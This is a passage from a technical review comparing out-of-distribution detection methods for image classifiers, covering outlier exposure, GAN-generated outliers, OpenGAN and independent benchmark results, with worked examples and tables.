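s₁ and s₂ rate A as more like an ID image than B, while s₃ reverses the order. OE gives the most weight to the class prediction. s₁ is the best possible score if the test outliers come from the same source as the training outliers. If the test outliers are very different from the training outliers, p(ID|x) becomes less informative and the class prediction helps, as Bitterwolf and colleagues saw when they used only house numbers as training outliers.

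The choice among methods that train on outliers made little difference when those outliers were diverse. Bitterwolf and colleagues used the same type of network and training schedule for each method, and averaged FPR95 over five combinations of ID data and training outliers. The average was between 18% and 20% for OE, the extra class and a binary classifier that shared its layers with the ID classifier, compared with 61% for a plain classifier with MSP. They recommend s₂ as the safest choice when the test outliers are unknown.

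With CIFAR-10 as ID, the binary classifier's average FPR95 was 19.6% when it shared layers and 23.5% when it was a separate network. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the difference was less than one percentage point. A separate binary classifier is still useful because it can be trained on ID images without class labels.

*OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) describes outlier exposure as training a binary classifier, which it uses as one of its baselines. The scores for this baseline are therefore not results for the loss that Hendrycks and colleagues used.

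### Generating outliers near the ID classes

A model trained without outliers can estimate the probability density of ID images and flag images with a low density. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that a perfect density estimate ranks images in the same order as an ideal binary classifier trained to separate ID images from uniform noise. A classifier can separate photographs from noise without learning much about how a horse differs from a giraffe. This may explain why density estimates often detect outliers poorly, and it suggests that generated outliers should be much closer to the ID images than noise is.

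A generative adversarial network (GAN) can produce such images. Its generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and its discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between improving D at telling real images from generated ones and improving G at making images that D classifies as real. An ordinary GAN therefore learns to imitate the ID images, so it must be modified to produce outliers.

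#### Low confidence at the boundary

*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) introduced training a classifier towards even probabilities on outliers, which Hendrycks and colleagues later adopted. The 2017 paper uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a prediction is from even. This equals H(U; f(x)) minus the constant log K, so it has the same effect on training as the outlier term in OE. The three-class prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a divergence of 1.98, and an even prediction has a divergence of zero.

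Lee and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to illustrate why outliers near the ID data are useful. When they spread 100 outlier points over a square with sides of 100 units, the classifier remained overconfident in areas near the ID points. When they drew 100 points from a central square with sides of 40 units, the classifier was confident only around the ID points. The smaller square has less than a sixth of the area, so the same number of points covered it much more densely.

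To get similar outliers for images, they train a GAN and the classifier together. Each round has three steps:

1. Update the discriminator to separate ID images from generated ones.
2. Update the generator so that the discriminator accepts its images as real and the classifier gives them even probabilities.
3. Update the classifier to label ID images correctly and give even probabilities to generated images. A weight β plays the role of λ.

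The generator's two goals conflict. The discriminator's response keeps the images close to the ID data, while the classifier's response moves them away from any recognisable class. Training doesn't always balance the two well. When Lee and colleagues tried the generator on MNIST, most of its images looked less like digits than those of an ordinary GAN, but some still resembled new digits. A clear digit generated as an outlier would have the same effect as a frog left among real training outliers.

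The discriminator's update increases the common objective. Lee and colleagues assume that every step reduces it when they argue that the procedure must converge, so their argument doesn't guarantee convergence.

The method does not train on real outliers, but Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each test outlier dataset to choose β, the batch size and the learning rate. They considered 21 values of β, 2 batch sizes and 3 learning rates, or 126 combinations. Because of this tuning, Hendrycks and colleagues declined to compare their scores directly with this method's.

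#### Counterfactual images

Neal and colleagues generate their outliers before training the final classifier. They begin with a real ID image and ask what it would look like if it belonged to none of the ID classes but changed as little as possible. They call the result a counterfactual image. The procedure is:

1. Train an ordinary classifier C on the K ID classes. On the same images, train a GAN with an encoder E, which turns an image into a list of numbers (its code) that the generator can turn back into an image.
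2. Pick a random ID training image x and compute its code E(x).
3. Starting from that code, adjust z in small steps to reduce ‖z − E(x)‖² + log(1 + Σ exp C_i(G(z))), where C_i is the classifier's logit for class i.
4. Turn the final z into an image and label it as class K+1.
5. Repeat until there are 6,400 such images, then train a new classifier on K+1 classes, starting from the weights of C.

The distance term keeps the new code close to the original. The logarithm is the classification loss for an unknown class whose logit is fixed at zero. With three ID classes and logits of 6, 0 and 0, the loss is 6.0 and the probability of "unknown" is 0.2%. If z changes until all three logits are −3, the loss falls to 0.14 and the probability rises to 87%.

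The final score is the probability of class K+1 minus the largest probability of any ID class, so a higher score means the image is more likely to be an outlier.

Neal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no perfect test for whether a generated image is an outlier, so they rely on low confidence from C, which an unusual but genuine ID image could also produce. They compared their method with a version of Generative OpenMax, an earlier method that mixes the codes of two ID images and keeps the result if the classifier's confidence is low. Mixing worked better for digits than for photographs. They suggest this is because a blend of two digits often looks like a plausible new symbol, while a blend of two animals may not look like anything real.

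### Reconstruction error as the score

Other methods score images with a generative model trained only on ID images. The model compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. It should rebuild ID images more accurately than outliers, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests an outlier.

Sun and Dong describe a version by Poojan Oza and Vishal Patel, called C2AE, that also uses the class labels. Oza and Patel first train an encoder with an ordinary classifier. They then fix the weights of both and train a decoder that receives the image's code together with a class label. The decoder learns to rebuild the image well when the label is right and badly when it is wrong. At test time, C2AE tries every label and uses the lowest reconstruction error.

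Suppose there are three classes and the threshold is 0.5. A test image with errors of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 fits the second class well, so the detector accepts it. An image with errors of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75 fits none of the classes, so the detector flags it.

Reconstruction error also depends on how complicated an image is. A plain outlier may be easy to reconstruct, while a detailed street scene can be hard to reconstruct even if it is ID, as Kong and Ramanan point out. They also tested BiGAN, a GAN with an encoder, on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and found that its discriminator detected outliers better than its reconstruction error did.

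### OpenGAN

OpenGAN builds on the binary classifier, adding generated outliers to the real ones. (The name is ambiguous, because Ditria, Meyer and Drummond (2020), in *OpenGAN*, use it for a different method that generates images of new classes.) Kong and Ramanan train a discriminator D and a generator G on the objective

max over D, min over G: E_ID[log D(x)] + λ_o × E_out[log(1 − D(x))] + λ_G × E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

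D(x) is the estimated probability that x is ID. The three expectations E are averages over ID examples, real training outliers and generated outliers. Updates to D increase the objective by raising D(x) for ID examples and lowering it for both kinds of outliers. Updates to G decrease the objective by raising D(G(z)), which makes the generated outliers harder to recognise.

For example, suppose λ_o is 1, λ_G is 0.2, and D gives 0.9 to an ID example, 0.2 to a real outlier and 0.6 to a generated one. The objective is −0.11 − 0.22 − 0.18 = −0.51. If D lowers its output for the generated outlier to 0.1, the objective rises to −0.35. If G instead improves the outlier until D gives it 0.9, the objective falls to −0.79.

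Setting λ_G to zero removes the generator's influence and leaves the binary classifier. Setting λ_o to zero removes the real training outliers and leaves an ordinary GAN, which Kong and Ramanan call OpenGAN-0 when they use its discriminator as the detector.

OpenGAN fixed λ_o at 1 and tried 18 values of λ_G between 0.05 and 0.90 in its experiments on classifying individual pixels in street scenes. When the discriminator worked on features, the best values on the validation set were between 0.05 and 0.20. Lower values of λ_G seemed to work better when more real outliers were available, but the relationship wasn't clear.

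#### Why it uses features instead of pixels

The examples x can be images, but OpenGAN works better when they are features from an existing classifier. A 64×64 colour image from Tiny ImageNet contains 12,288 numbers, while a ResNet-18 feature vector contains 512. With features, the generator only has to produce a plausible list of 512 numbers and doesn't need to create realistic textures or outlines.

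The features also retain what the classifier has learned about its classes, so the discriminator doesn't have to learn to recognise objects from scratch. It can be a small network of about 2 MB, and the classifier stays unchanged, so it keeps its accuracy on ID images. But the discriminator can't recover information the classifier has discarded. If the classifier produces nearly identical features for a giraffe and a horse, the discriminator can't tell them apart.

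#### Why the discriminator is the score

Lee et al. and Neal et al. use their GANs to train a classifier, and their final score doesn't use the discriminator. OpenGAN's discriminator learns to separate ID examples from outliers, so its output D(x) can serve directly as an ID score. OpenGAN's generator is not needed after training.

D(x) estimates p(ID|x), so it corresponds to s₁ and doesn't depend on how confident the classifier is in any class. Its values aren't well calibrated. Kong and Ramanan warn that a threshold of 0.5 won't reliably separate ID from OOD inputs. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on how the scores are ranked.

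### Why a perfect GAN would be a useless detector

For a given generator, the ideal discriminator can be written in terms of the density of each kind of example at x:

D(x) = p_ID(x) / (p_ID(x) + λ_o × p_out(x) + λ_G × p_G(x))

In OpenGAN-0, λ_o is zero, and this example sets λ_G to 1. Early in training, the generator is poor, so real ID examples may be nine times as common as generated ones at some point x, which gives D(x) = 0.9. As the generator improves, the two densities become more similar. Once it imitates the ID data perfectly, they are equal and D(x) is 0.5 for every ID example. A real outlier that resembles neither the ID examples nor the generated ones doesn't influence training, so the objective doesn't determine its score. The discriminator then can't reliably separate it from the ID examples.

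Real training outliers should make this less of a problem. If p_G equals p_ID but λ_o isn't zero, D(x) is still higher where ID examples are common relative to real outliers. D then ranks inputs in the same order as the plain binary classifier, so the detector still works but gains nothing from the generator.

GAN training is unstable and rarely reaches this end point, but Kong and Ramanan found that the best discriminators often came from the middle of training. They therefore save a copy of the discriminator, called a checkpoint, after each epoch and choose among them:

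1. Run every checkpoint on ID validation images and real validation outliers.
2. Keep the one that separates the two groups best.
3. Use it without further changes on the test images.

Generated outliers can't replace real ones when choosing a discriminator checkpoint. Kong and Ramanan found no correlation between how well a checkpoint separated real examples from generated ones and how well it detected real outliers. The last checkpoint and the one with the lowest training error also worked poorly. Inspecting the generated images is a common way to choose a GAN's generator, but it is of little use for judging the discriminator.

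Using the last checkpoint may be less of a problem for full OpenGAN, as the formula suggests. In one comparison across datasets, Kong and Ramanan used the last checkpoint for full OpenGAN and a selected checkpoint for OpenGAN-0. With features, both had an average AUROC of 98.4%.

OpenGAN-0 thus trains without real outliers but still uses them to choose a checkpoint. It depends on them less than if it trained on them, because choosing one of 50 checkpoints takes less than six bits of information, while training adjusts hundreds of thousands of weights. An unsuitable validation set can still lead to a bad choice. With Tiny ImageNet as ID and CIFAR-10 images as validation outliers, the pixel version of OpenGAN-0 had an AUROC of 55% on MNIST digits, although the feature version reached 99.7%.

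Another concern is that, in the experiments that split one dataset by class, the validation outliers come from the same classes as the test outliers, because there are no other outlier classes. Even the images may be the same, since Kong and Ramanan use the term "val-set" both when choosing checkpoints and when reporting the AUROC. This puts methods that have no access to these classes before the test at a disadvantage.

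### The outliers that each method uses

The table shows the outliers in the experiments described above. "Real" means photographs or other data that the researchers didn't generate.

| Method | Training outliers | Validation outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | none | none | none |
| Outlier exposure | real | noise and altered ID images, to choose λ | none |
| Binary classifier | real | optional, to choose settings | none |
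| Extra class (K+1) | real | optional, to choose settings | none |
| Boundary GAN (Lee and colleagues) | none | real, from each test dataset | images, made during classifier training |
| Counterfactual images (Neal and colleagues) | none | none described | 6,400 images, made before the final training |
| Reconstruction error (C2AE) | none | the test outliers, according to Kong and Ramanan | none |
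| OpenGAN-0 | none | real, to choose the checkpoint | features or images, made during training |
| OpenGAN | real | real, to choose λ_G and usually the checkpoint | features or images, made during training |

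## How do the methods compare on these splits?

OE improves on MSP in most of the comparisons below, whether its developers or other researchers ran them. OpenGAN's developers report AUROCs above 90% on class splits and 98% across datasets, but in an independent benchmark it barely beat chance on CIFAR-10. The comparisons date from 2018 to 2024 and mostly use small convolutional networks.

### Outlier exposure and GAN outliers in 2018

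In their main experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier, fine-tuned a copy with OE, and scored both with MSP. The table shows the average AUROC over all test outlier sets and ten runs.

| ID dataset | MSP | MSP after OE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 14.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 27.3 |
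| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 24.1 |

Some of the test outliers are very easy to detect. For CIFAR-10, three of the eight outlier sets are artificial (two of random noise and one of blurry shapes), and OE scores above 99% on all three. On the other five, OE raises the average from about 89.1% to 96.6%. This gain is only one point smaller than the gain across all eight sets, so the artificial outliers don't explain it.

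The large gains in the last two rows are less convincing because the training outliers for these classifiers came from ImageNet-22K. OE raised the Places365 classifier's AUROC by 23.5 points on ImageNet-1K outliers but by only 1.6 points on unfamiliar scenes.

A smaller experiment in the same paper compares real outliers with the boundary GAN of Lee and colleagues. It had three steps:

1. Train a classifier with Lee and colleagues' public code and score it with MSP.
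2. Train a second classifier with the same architecture together with the GAN, and score it with MSP.
3. Fine-tune the second classifier with OE and score it again.

| ID dataset | Measure | MSP | MSP with GAN | MSP with GAN, then OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | False alarms at 95% of outliers caught | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |
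| CIFAR-100 | False alarms at 95% of outliers caught | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |

The GAN raised the AUROC by about two points, and OE then added about eight. On CIFAR-10, the GAN also raised the false-alarm rate by five points. Both measures can rise together because the false-alarm rate depends on the outliers that are hardest to catch, while AUROC covers all of them.

The last column includes the GAN, so this experiment doesn't show how OE alone would have done on the same network. In the main experiment, OE without a GAN reached 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on CIFAR-100, both higher than the figures in the last column. This comparison is rough because the networks were trained differently, but it gives no sign that generated outliers add anything once a method has a varied set of real ones.

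The GAN also ran under stricter conditions than in its original paper. Hendrycks and colleagues used the code's default settings and tested a single model on all outliers, rather than tuning it for each test outlier dataset as Lee and colleagues had. This is fairer, but some of the GAN's weakness could come from default settings that didn't suit the new conditions.

The two papers also used different real outliers. Lee and colleagues found that a GAN can be a better source of outliers for CIFAR classifiers than images of house numbers, while the 2018 OE experiments used a large set of varied web photographs. The results are compatible, since a GAN might help more than a narrow set of real images but less than a varied one.

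The comparison covers only the CIFAR datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues left out Tiny ImageNet and Places365 because DCGANs, an early type of GAN, could not reliably generate images like those in these datasets.

#### Other scores than MSP

OE also improved detectors that don't use MSP. One of them adds a second output to the network, called a confidence branch, that estimates how reliable the network's prediction is. OE raised the branch's average AUROC from 86.9% to 93.7% with CIFAR-10 as ID, and from 63.4% to 90.6% with Tiny ImageNet as ID. Before OE, the branch's Tiny ImageNet score was below that of plain MSP on the same network.

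The improvement was also large for PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is. Trained on CIFAR-10, it assigned higher probability to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, so its AUROC on them was 15.8%, far below chance. OE raised this to 75.8%, and the average over eight outlier sets from 65.8% to 83.7%. That average was still lower than the 89.3% that MSP, a simpler detector, achieved on the same outliers without OE.

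Results differ on whether adding a class for outliers works as well as OE's method of training the classifier to give outliers equal probability across the inlier classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found the extra class less competitive, even with OE. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found the two about equal when they used the same network and training schedule for both. The later result is stronger evidence about the loss itself because fewer other things differed between the methods.

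### OpenGAN on class splits

Kong and Ramanan tested OpenGAN-0 on splits that, like those of Neal and colleagues, divide the classes of a single dataset into inliers and outliers. OpenGAN-0 reached an AUROC of 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and 90.7% on Tiny ImageNet when it worked on features. In 2018, Neal and colleagues had measured AUROCs of 67.7% and 57.7% for MSP on these datasets, and none of their four methods exceeded 69.9% on CIFAR-10.

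Classifiers also improved in those years, so the GAN doesn't account for the whole difference of about 30 points. Vaze, Han and colleagues found in *Open-Set Recognition* that a classifier's ability to reject unknown classes correlates strongly with its accuracy on the known ones. Wang and colleagues later ran MSP and Max-Logit on splits of the same kind with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The table compares the results.

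| Detector | Published | CIFAR-10 split | Tiny ImageNet split |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2018 | 67.7% | 57.7% |
| MSP | 2024 | 91.8% | 79.8% |
| Max-Logit | 2024 | 92.5% | 81.3% |
| OpenGAN-0 on features | 2021 | 97.3% | 90.7% |

MSP gained 24 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on Tiny ImageNet with no change to how its score is computed. Those gains equal about four-fifths of the difference between OpenGAN-0 and the 2018 baseline on CIFAR-10, and two-thirds on Tiny ImageNet. OpenGAN-0 beats Max-Logit by 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.4 on Tiny ImageNet.

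Even these smaller gaps are uncertain. If the papers drew different splits, that alone could change the difference on CIFAR-10 by two or three points. OpenGAN-0 also had an advantage over MSP and Max-Logit, because Kong and Ramanan chose its checkpoint using outliers from the same classes as the test outliers.

#### Does it matter whether the images were the same?

For OpenGAN, Kong and Ramanan may have chosen checkpoints on the same images they used to compute the reported AUROC, but their wording is ambiguous. According to Zhang and colleagues, the papers that introduced OpenGAN, ODIN, MDS and G-ODIN all tuned settings or selected models directly on test images.

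Reusing images and reusing classes can both inflate a score, but by different amounts. The effect of reusing images is easy to estimate. The official CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, so a six-class split has 6,000 ID images and 4,000 outliers. At an AUROC of 97%, the standard error from the choice of images is about 0.2 percentage points.

If 50 checkpoints were equally good and their scores differed only by independent errors of this kind, the best score would be about 2.25 standard errors above the average, so choosing it would add less than half a point. The real effect should be smaller, because all the checkpoints are scored on the same images and their errors are similar. The same calculation gives roughly one point on Tiny ImageNet, because it has fewer test images per class.

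Reusing the classes could matter much more. Suppose one checkpoint detects cats well but misses trucks, and another does the opposite. If the test outliers include cats but not trucks, validating on cats favours the first checkpoint, even if none of the validation images appear in the test. Its score then applies to a user who already has examples of the outliers to expect, and is weaker evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar ones.

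### OpenGAN across datasets

A second experiment comes closer to testing unfamiliar outliers. Kong and Ramanan used Tiny ImageNet as the ID dataset and took the training or validation outliers from one other dataset at a time. They tested each detector on several outlier datasets and averaged the results.

The published averages include runs in which the test outliers came from the same dataset as the outliers used for training or tuning. These runs break the rule against shared classes, so the last column of the table excludes them.

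| Detector | Input | Published average AUROC | Average without shared datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier | pixels | 63.4% | 51.2% |
| Binary classifier | features | 91.8% | 89.3% |
| OpenGAN-0 | features | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| OpenGAN | features | 98.4% | 98.0% |

The change is largest for the binary classifier on pixels, which scores barely above chance on outliers from a new dataset. A few very high scores can hide this in an average. For example, with four outlier datasets, four of the 16 combinations use the same dataset for training and testing. A detector that scores 100% on those four and 51.2% on the other twelve averages 63.4%.

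The recalculation increases OpenGAN's lead over the binary classifier on features from 6.6 to 8.7 points. OpenGAN ranks 2% of pairs wrongly, compared with 10.7% for the binary classifier.

Most of the improvement over pixels still comes from the features. Switching the binary classifier's input from pixels to features adds 38 points, more than four times what OpenGAN adds on top. Comparing OpenGAN on features with an older GAN method on pixels would therefore mostly measure the effect of the features.

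OpenGAN and OpenGAN-0 have the same average, although OpenGAN-0 used real outliers only to choose its checkpoint. In this experiment, a few real outliers seem to have been about as useful for choosing a discriminator as for training one.

The main limitation is that the outliers come from other datasets, so a detector can recognise many of them from their source, as when it separates digits from object photographs. Scores of 98% also leave little room for a better method to show an advantage. Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 share some classes, so some of the images treated as outliers in the CIFAR-10 runs belong to inlier classes.

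### OpenGAN on street scenes

In a third experiment, the task was to classify individual pixels in Cityscapes, a collection of photographs of city streets. ID pixels and outlier pixels come from the same photographs, so they share a camera, light and resolution, and a detector can't separate them by their source.

| Detector | Real outliers in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN-0 | no | 70.9% |
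| MSP | no | 72.1% |
| Binary classifier | yes | 86.1% |
| OpenGAN | yes | 88.5% |

OpenGAN-0 matched full OpenGAN when the outliers came from other datasets. Here, where the outliers are unusual parts of the same pictures, it is 17.6 points behind full OpenGAN and slightly behind plain MSP. Choosing a good checkpoint was enough in the cross-dataset setting, but not here.

The generator adds 2.4 points to the binary classifier. Some of this gain could come from tuning, because Kong and Ramanan tried 18 values of the generator's weight λ_G and the binary classifier has no such setting. Pixels of the same object also tend to get similar scores, so the test contains far fewer independent examples than pixels, and a few large objects can move the result.

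The high scores of the last two methods probably depend on the training and test outliers being of the same kind, since both sets come from Cityscapes. This setup is realistic for a company that has already collected and labelled street scenes, but the scores provide little evidence about how well the methods detect objects that never appeared in the training photographs.

The three experiments support using a classifier's features and, where possible, real training outliers. They support the generator less clearly, because its strongest result, the 8.7 points across datasets, comes where the outliers are also easiest to detect.

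### Independent tests of the methods

Zhang and colleagues ran MSP, OpenGAN and OE on the same ID datasets and test outliers, with the separate validation and training outliers described earlier. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of AUROC over three training runs.

| ID dataset | Outliers | MSP | OpenGAN | OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0% ± 0.3 | 53.7% ± 7.7 | 94.8% ± 0.2 |
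| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7% ± 0.4 | 54.6% ± 15.5 | 96.0% ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3% ± 0.1 | 66.0% ± 1.3 | 88.3% ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8% ± 0.4 | 67.9% ± 7.2 | 81.4% ± 1.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3% ± 0.1 | 59.8% ± 3.4 | 84.8% ± 0.2 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1% ± 0.1 | 73.2% ± 4.1 | 89.0% ± 0.2 |

OpenGAN scores between 10 and 36 points below MSP in every row. It has no score for ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues explain that OpenGAN had not shown success on that dataset and would need substantial changes to work with ImageNet models.

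The gap between OpenGAN and OE is not a fair comparison of the full methods. Zhang and colleagues list OpenGAN with the post-hoc detectors, not with the methods that train on outliers, so they probably used OpenGAN-0, while OE learned from hundreds of outlier classes.

#### Where OE helps

OE improves on MSP in five of the six rows. Among the methods in the benchmark's main results, it has the highest near-OOD average on all three ID datasets, but not the highest far-OOD average on any of them. It lowers classification accuracy slightly, by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

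Some methods that don't use outliers do better on the far group. RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise how an image has been rotated, reaches 96.6% on CIFAR-10 and 88.4% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-200, the post-hoc detector ASH reaches 93.9%, almost five points more than OE.

This pattern is surprising, since one might expect varied training outliers to help most with test outliers that look nothing like the ID images. Zhang and colleagues attribute OE's near-OOD lead on CIFAR-100 to the resemblance between its training outliers and the Tiny ImageNet test images.

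All of OE's gain could have come from Tiny ImageNet, which makes up the near group for CIFAR-100 together with CIFAR-10. If OE had scored 100% on Tiny ImageNet, an average of 88.3% would mean it scored 76.6% on CIFAR-10, which is lower than MSP's average for the group. In 2018, OE improved a CIFAR-100 classifier's detection of CIFAR-10 images by only 0.3 points.

Training with outliers doesn't guarantee a good score. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, MixOE scores 88.7%, less than one point above plain MSP. On the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-200, UDG scores only 74.3%, and its classifier labels 68.1% of ID images correctly, compared with 86.4% for ordinary training.

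Artificial outliers can also work better than they do in OpenGAN. VOS and NPOS create outliers in feature space without a GAN. On CIFAR-10, VOS scores 87.7% on near outliers and 90.8% on far outliers, about the same as MSP, while NPOS scores 89.8% and 94.1%. Both score far higher than OpenGAN, though lower than OE on near outliers.

#### OE on larger datasets

Wang and colleagues ran a second independent test of OE, which did not include OpenGAN. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on six outlier datasets. OE scored nearly perfectly on most of them. It also often improved results on class splits, but the gains were smaller.

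The near-perfect scores are weak evidence that the methods can detect difficult outliers. Plain MSP already averaged 93.4% on the six datasets, which include house numbers, textures and several sets of scenes, but no collection of objects such as CIFAR-100. One of the six is the resized version of LSUN, which Zhang and colleagues exclude because of its visible artefacts.

On their larger benchmark, with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset, Wang and colleagues found that OE performed poorly while Max-Logit still did well. They measured distances between images in feature space and concluded that OE's success on small benchmarks is largely due to overlap between the training and test outliers. For ImageNet-1K, it is harder to find training outliers that cover everything a test might contain.

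This agrees with the ImageNet-200 results above, where OE gained 1.5 points on near outliers and lost 1.1 on far ones. However, part of Wang and colleagues' benchmark tests whether detectors flag corrupted or restyled images of ID classes, which count as ID here, so only its results on new classes are relevant for comparing OE with MSP.

### Why did OpenGAN do so much worse in the independent test?

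On CIFAR-10, OpenGAN-0 scored 97.3% on its developers' class splits, while OpenGAN scored 53.7% on Zhang and colleagues' near outliers. Differences in the split, the classifier, the validation outliers and the implementation could each contribute to this gap, and the published results allow a partial test of each.

The split is unlikely to explain much of the 44-point difference between OpenGAN's scores in the two tests. Whole CIFAR-10 with near outliers is a somewhat different task from a split with six ID classes, but the two are about equally difficult for MSP, which scored 91.8% on the class splits in Wang and colleagues' test and 88.0% on the near outliers in Zhang and colleagues' test.

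The number of ID classes doesn't fit as an explanation either. OpenGAN's developers obtained their 97.3% with only six, so the method doesn't seem to need a varied ID dataset, although Zhang and colleagues found better scores for it with 100 or 200 ID classes than with ten.

OpenGAN and MSP used the same classifier in the independent test, so a weak classifier can't explain the gap between them. Zhang and colleagues list an ID accuracy of 95.06% for both. Other detectors scored well using the same features. For example, KNN, which measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest training examples, reached 90.6% on the near outliers. The features therefore contained the information needed to detect most of these outliers.

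Better classifiers don't always improve detection. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found no clear detection advantage for two transformers that were about five points more accurate than a ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy and detection rose together on small datasets but moved in opposite directions on large ones. The correlation that Vaze and colleagues report helps explain the class-split results from 2018 to 2024, but it doesn't hold on every benchmark.

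The choice of validation outliers is a more plausible cause. Kong and Ramanan used outliers from the test classes to select checkpoints, whereas Zhang and colleagues required validation outliers to come from other classes. OpenGAN-0 depends heavily on checkpoint selection, so the stricter rule should lower its score.

However, two observations suggest that this is not the whole explanation. First, OpenGAN-0 reached 98.0% in the cross-dataset experiment, even though the validation and test outliers came from different datasets. Second, in the independent test, the validation outliers for CIFAR-10 come from Tiny ImageNet, which also supplies part of the near group, though from other classes. If a checkpoint had separated Tiny ImageNet from CIFAR-10 well, selection on those images should have found it, and the near-OOD average would probably be much higher than 53.7%. More likely, none of the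 available checkpoints was good, or the selection did not work as intended.

Both this and the variation between runs point to training or implementation as the cause. With three runs, a mean of 54.6% and a standard deviation of 15.5 points, at least one run must have scored below 46% on the far outliers. In that run, the discriminator ranked outliers as more ID-like than actual ID images more than half the time. MSP varied by less than half a point on the same classifiers.

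GANs are known for unstable training, and Kong and Ramanan suggest that this is why GAN discriminators had previously worked poorly as detectors. Zhang and colleagues used official implementations and settings where possible, but settings that worked originally may still have failed with another classifier, whose features can differ in size or spread.

A researcher could separate these causes by training OpenGAN-0 once with each implementation, on the same CIFAR-10 class split and with features from the same classifier, and saving all checkpoints. The researcher would then select a checkpoint from each set twice, once using outliers from the test classes and once using outliers from other classes.

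If both implementations score well with the first selection and poorly with the second, the choice of validation outliers is the main cause, and the original score depends on knowing the outlier classes beforehand. If one implementation scores poorly with both selections, its training is the cause, and the independent score underestimates the method.

### What would an even comparison hold equal?

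A comparison of OE and OpenGAN should start both methods from the same trained classifier. OpenGAN leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, while OE trains it for several more epochs. The comparison therefore needs a control trained for the same number of extra epochs on ID images alone, to separate the effect of the outliers from that of longer training. The comparison should also report ID accuracy for every method.

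A comparison should also train both methods on the same outlier images, but none of those above does this for the full version of OpenGAN and the loss that Hendrycks and colleagues used. Kong and Ramanan's binary classifier is a related baseline, but its results don't show how OE would have performed.

With the same classifier and the same outliers, each pair of methods would answer a different question:

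| Pair | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| OpenGAN and a binary classifier on features | the benefit of generated outliers when real ones are available |
| OpenGAN and OpenGAN-0 | the benefit of training on real outliers |
| OE and a binary classifier on features | the benefit of changing the classifier instead of adding a separate detector |
| OE and the control with extra epochs | the benefit of the outliers in OE |

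All methods should use the same validation outliers, from classes that appear in neither the training nor the test outliers. The number of candidate models each method can choose from also affects the comparison. Trying 18 values of λ_G with 50 checkpoints each would give OpenGAN 900 candidates, while Hendrycks and colleagues fixed one λ for all their image experiments. A fair rule could give each method the same number of candidates or the same computing time.

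The test should include near outliers as well as datasets from other sources, with separate results for each. For example, OpenGAN-0 performs about as well as OpenGAN on outliers from other datasets but much worse on Cityscapes, so averaging the two results would not accurately reflect either.

Finally, unstable methods need more training runs. OpenGAN's standard deviation is 15.5 points, so the average of three runs has a standard error of 9 points, and reducing that to one point would take about 240 runs. For MSP, three runs give a standard error of 0.25 points. When so many runs are impractical, reporting the score of every run is more informative than an average, because it shows the range of results a user might get from training OpenGAN once.

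## Is a class still unseen if the model was pretrained on it?

Many current classifiers start from a network pretrained on a much larger image collection and are then fine-tuned on the ID classes. A detector can therefore depend on a network that learned the test outlier classes during pretraining, even if its training outliers include none of those classes.

ImageNet-1K classifiers are often pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Five of the older test sets that *In or Out?* examined come from that collection, as does ImageNet-OOD. A network pretrained on all of ImageNet-21K has learned to label these classes, possibly from the same photographs. The CIFAR datasets have the same problem, because ImageNet-21K includes many classes related to theirs.

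OE teaches the network that a photograph of a fungus belongs to none of the ID classes. Pretraining instead teaches it "fungus" as one label among thousands, and fine-tuning then replaces the final layer with one that has outputs only for the ID classes. Neither pretraining nor fine-tuning marks fungi as outliers, but the features may still separate fungi from the ID classes, and a detector that works on features can use that separation.

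### The gain from a pretrained transformer

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) measured how much pretraining helps on a difficult pair, with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as outliers. The best earlier AUROC they cite is about 85%. They fine-tuned several pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested each with two OOD scores, MSP and the Mahalanobis distance.

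| Network | Labels in pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 (convolutional) | yes | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| BiT R101x3 (convolutional) | yes | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained with DINO | no | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuning stopped early | yes | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | yes | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
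| ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 combined | yes | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |

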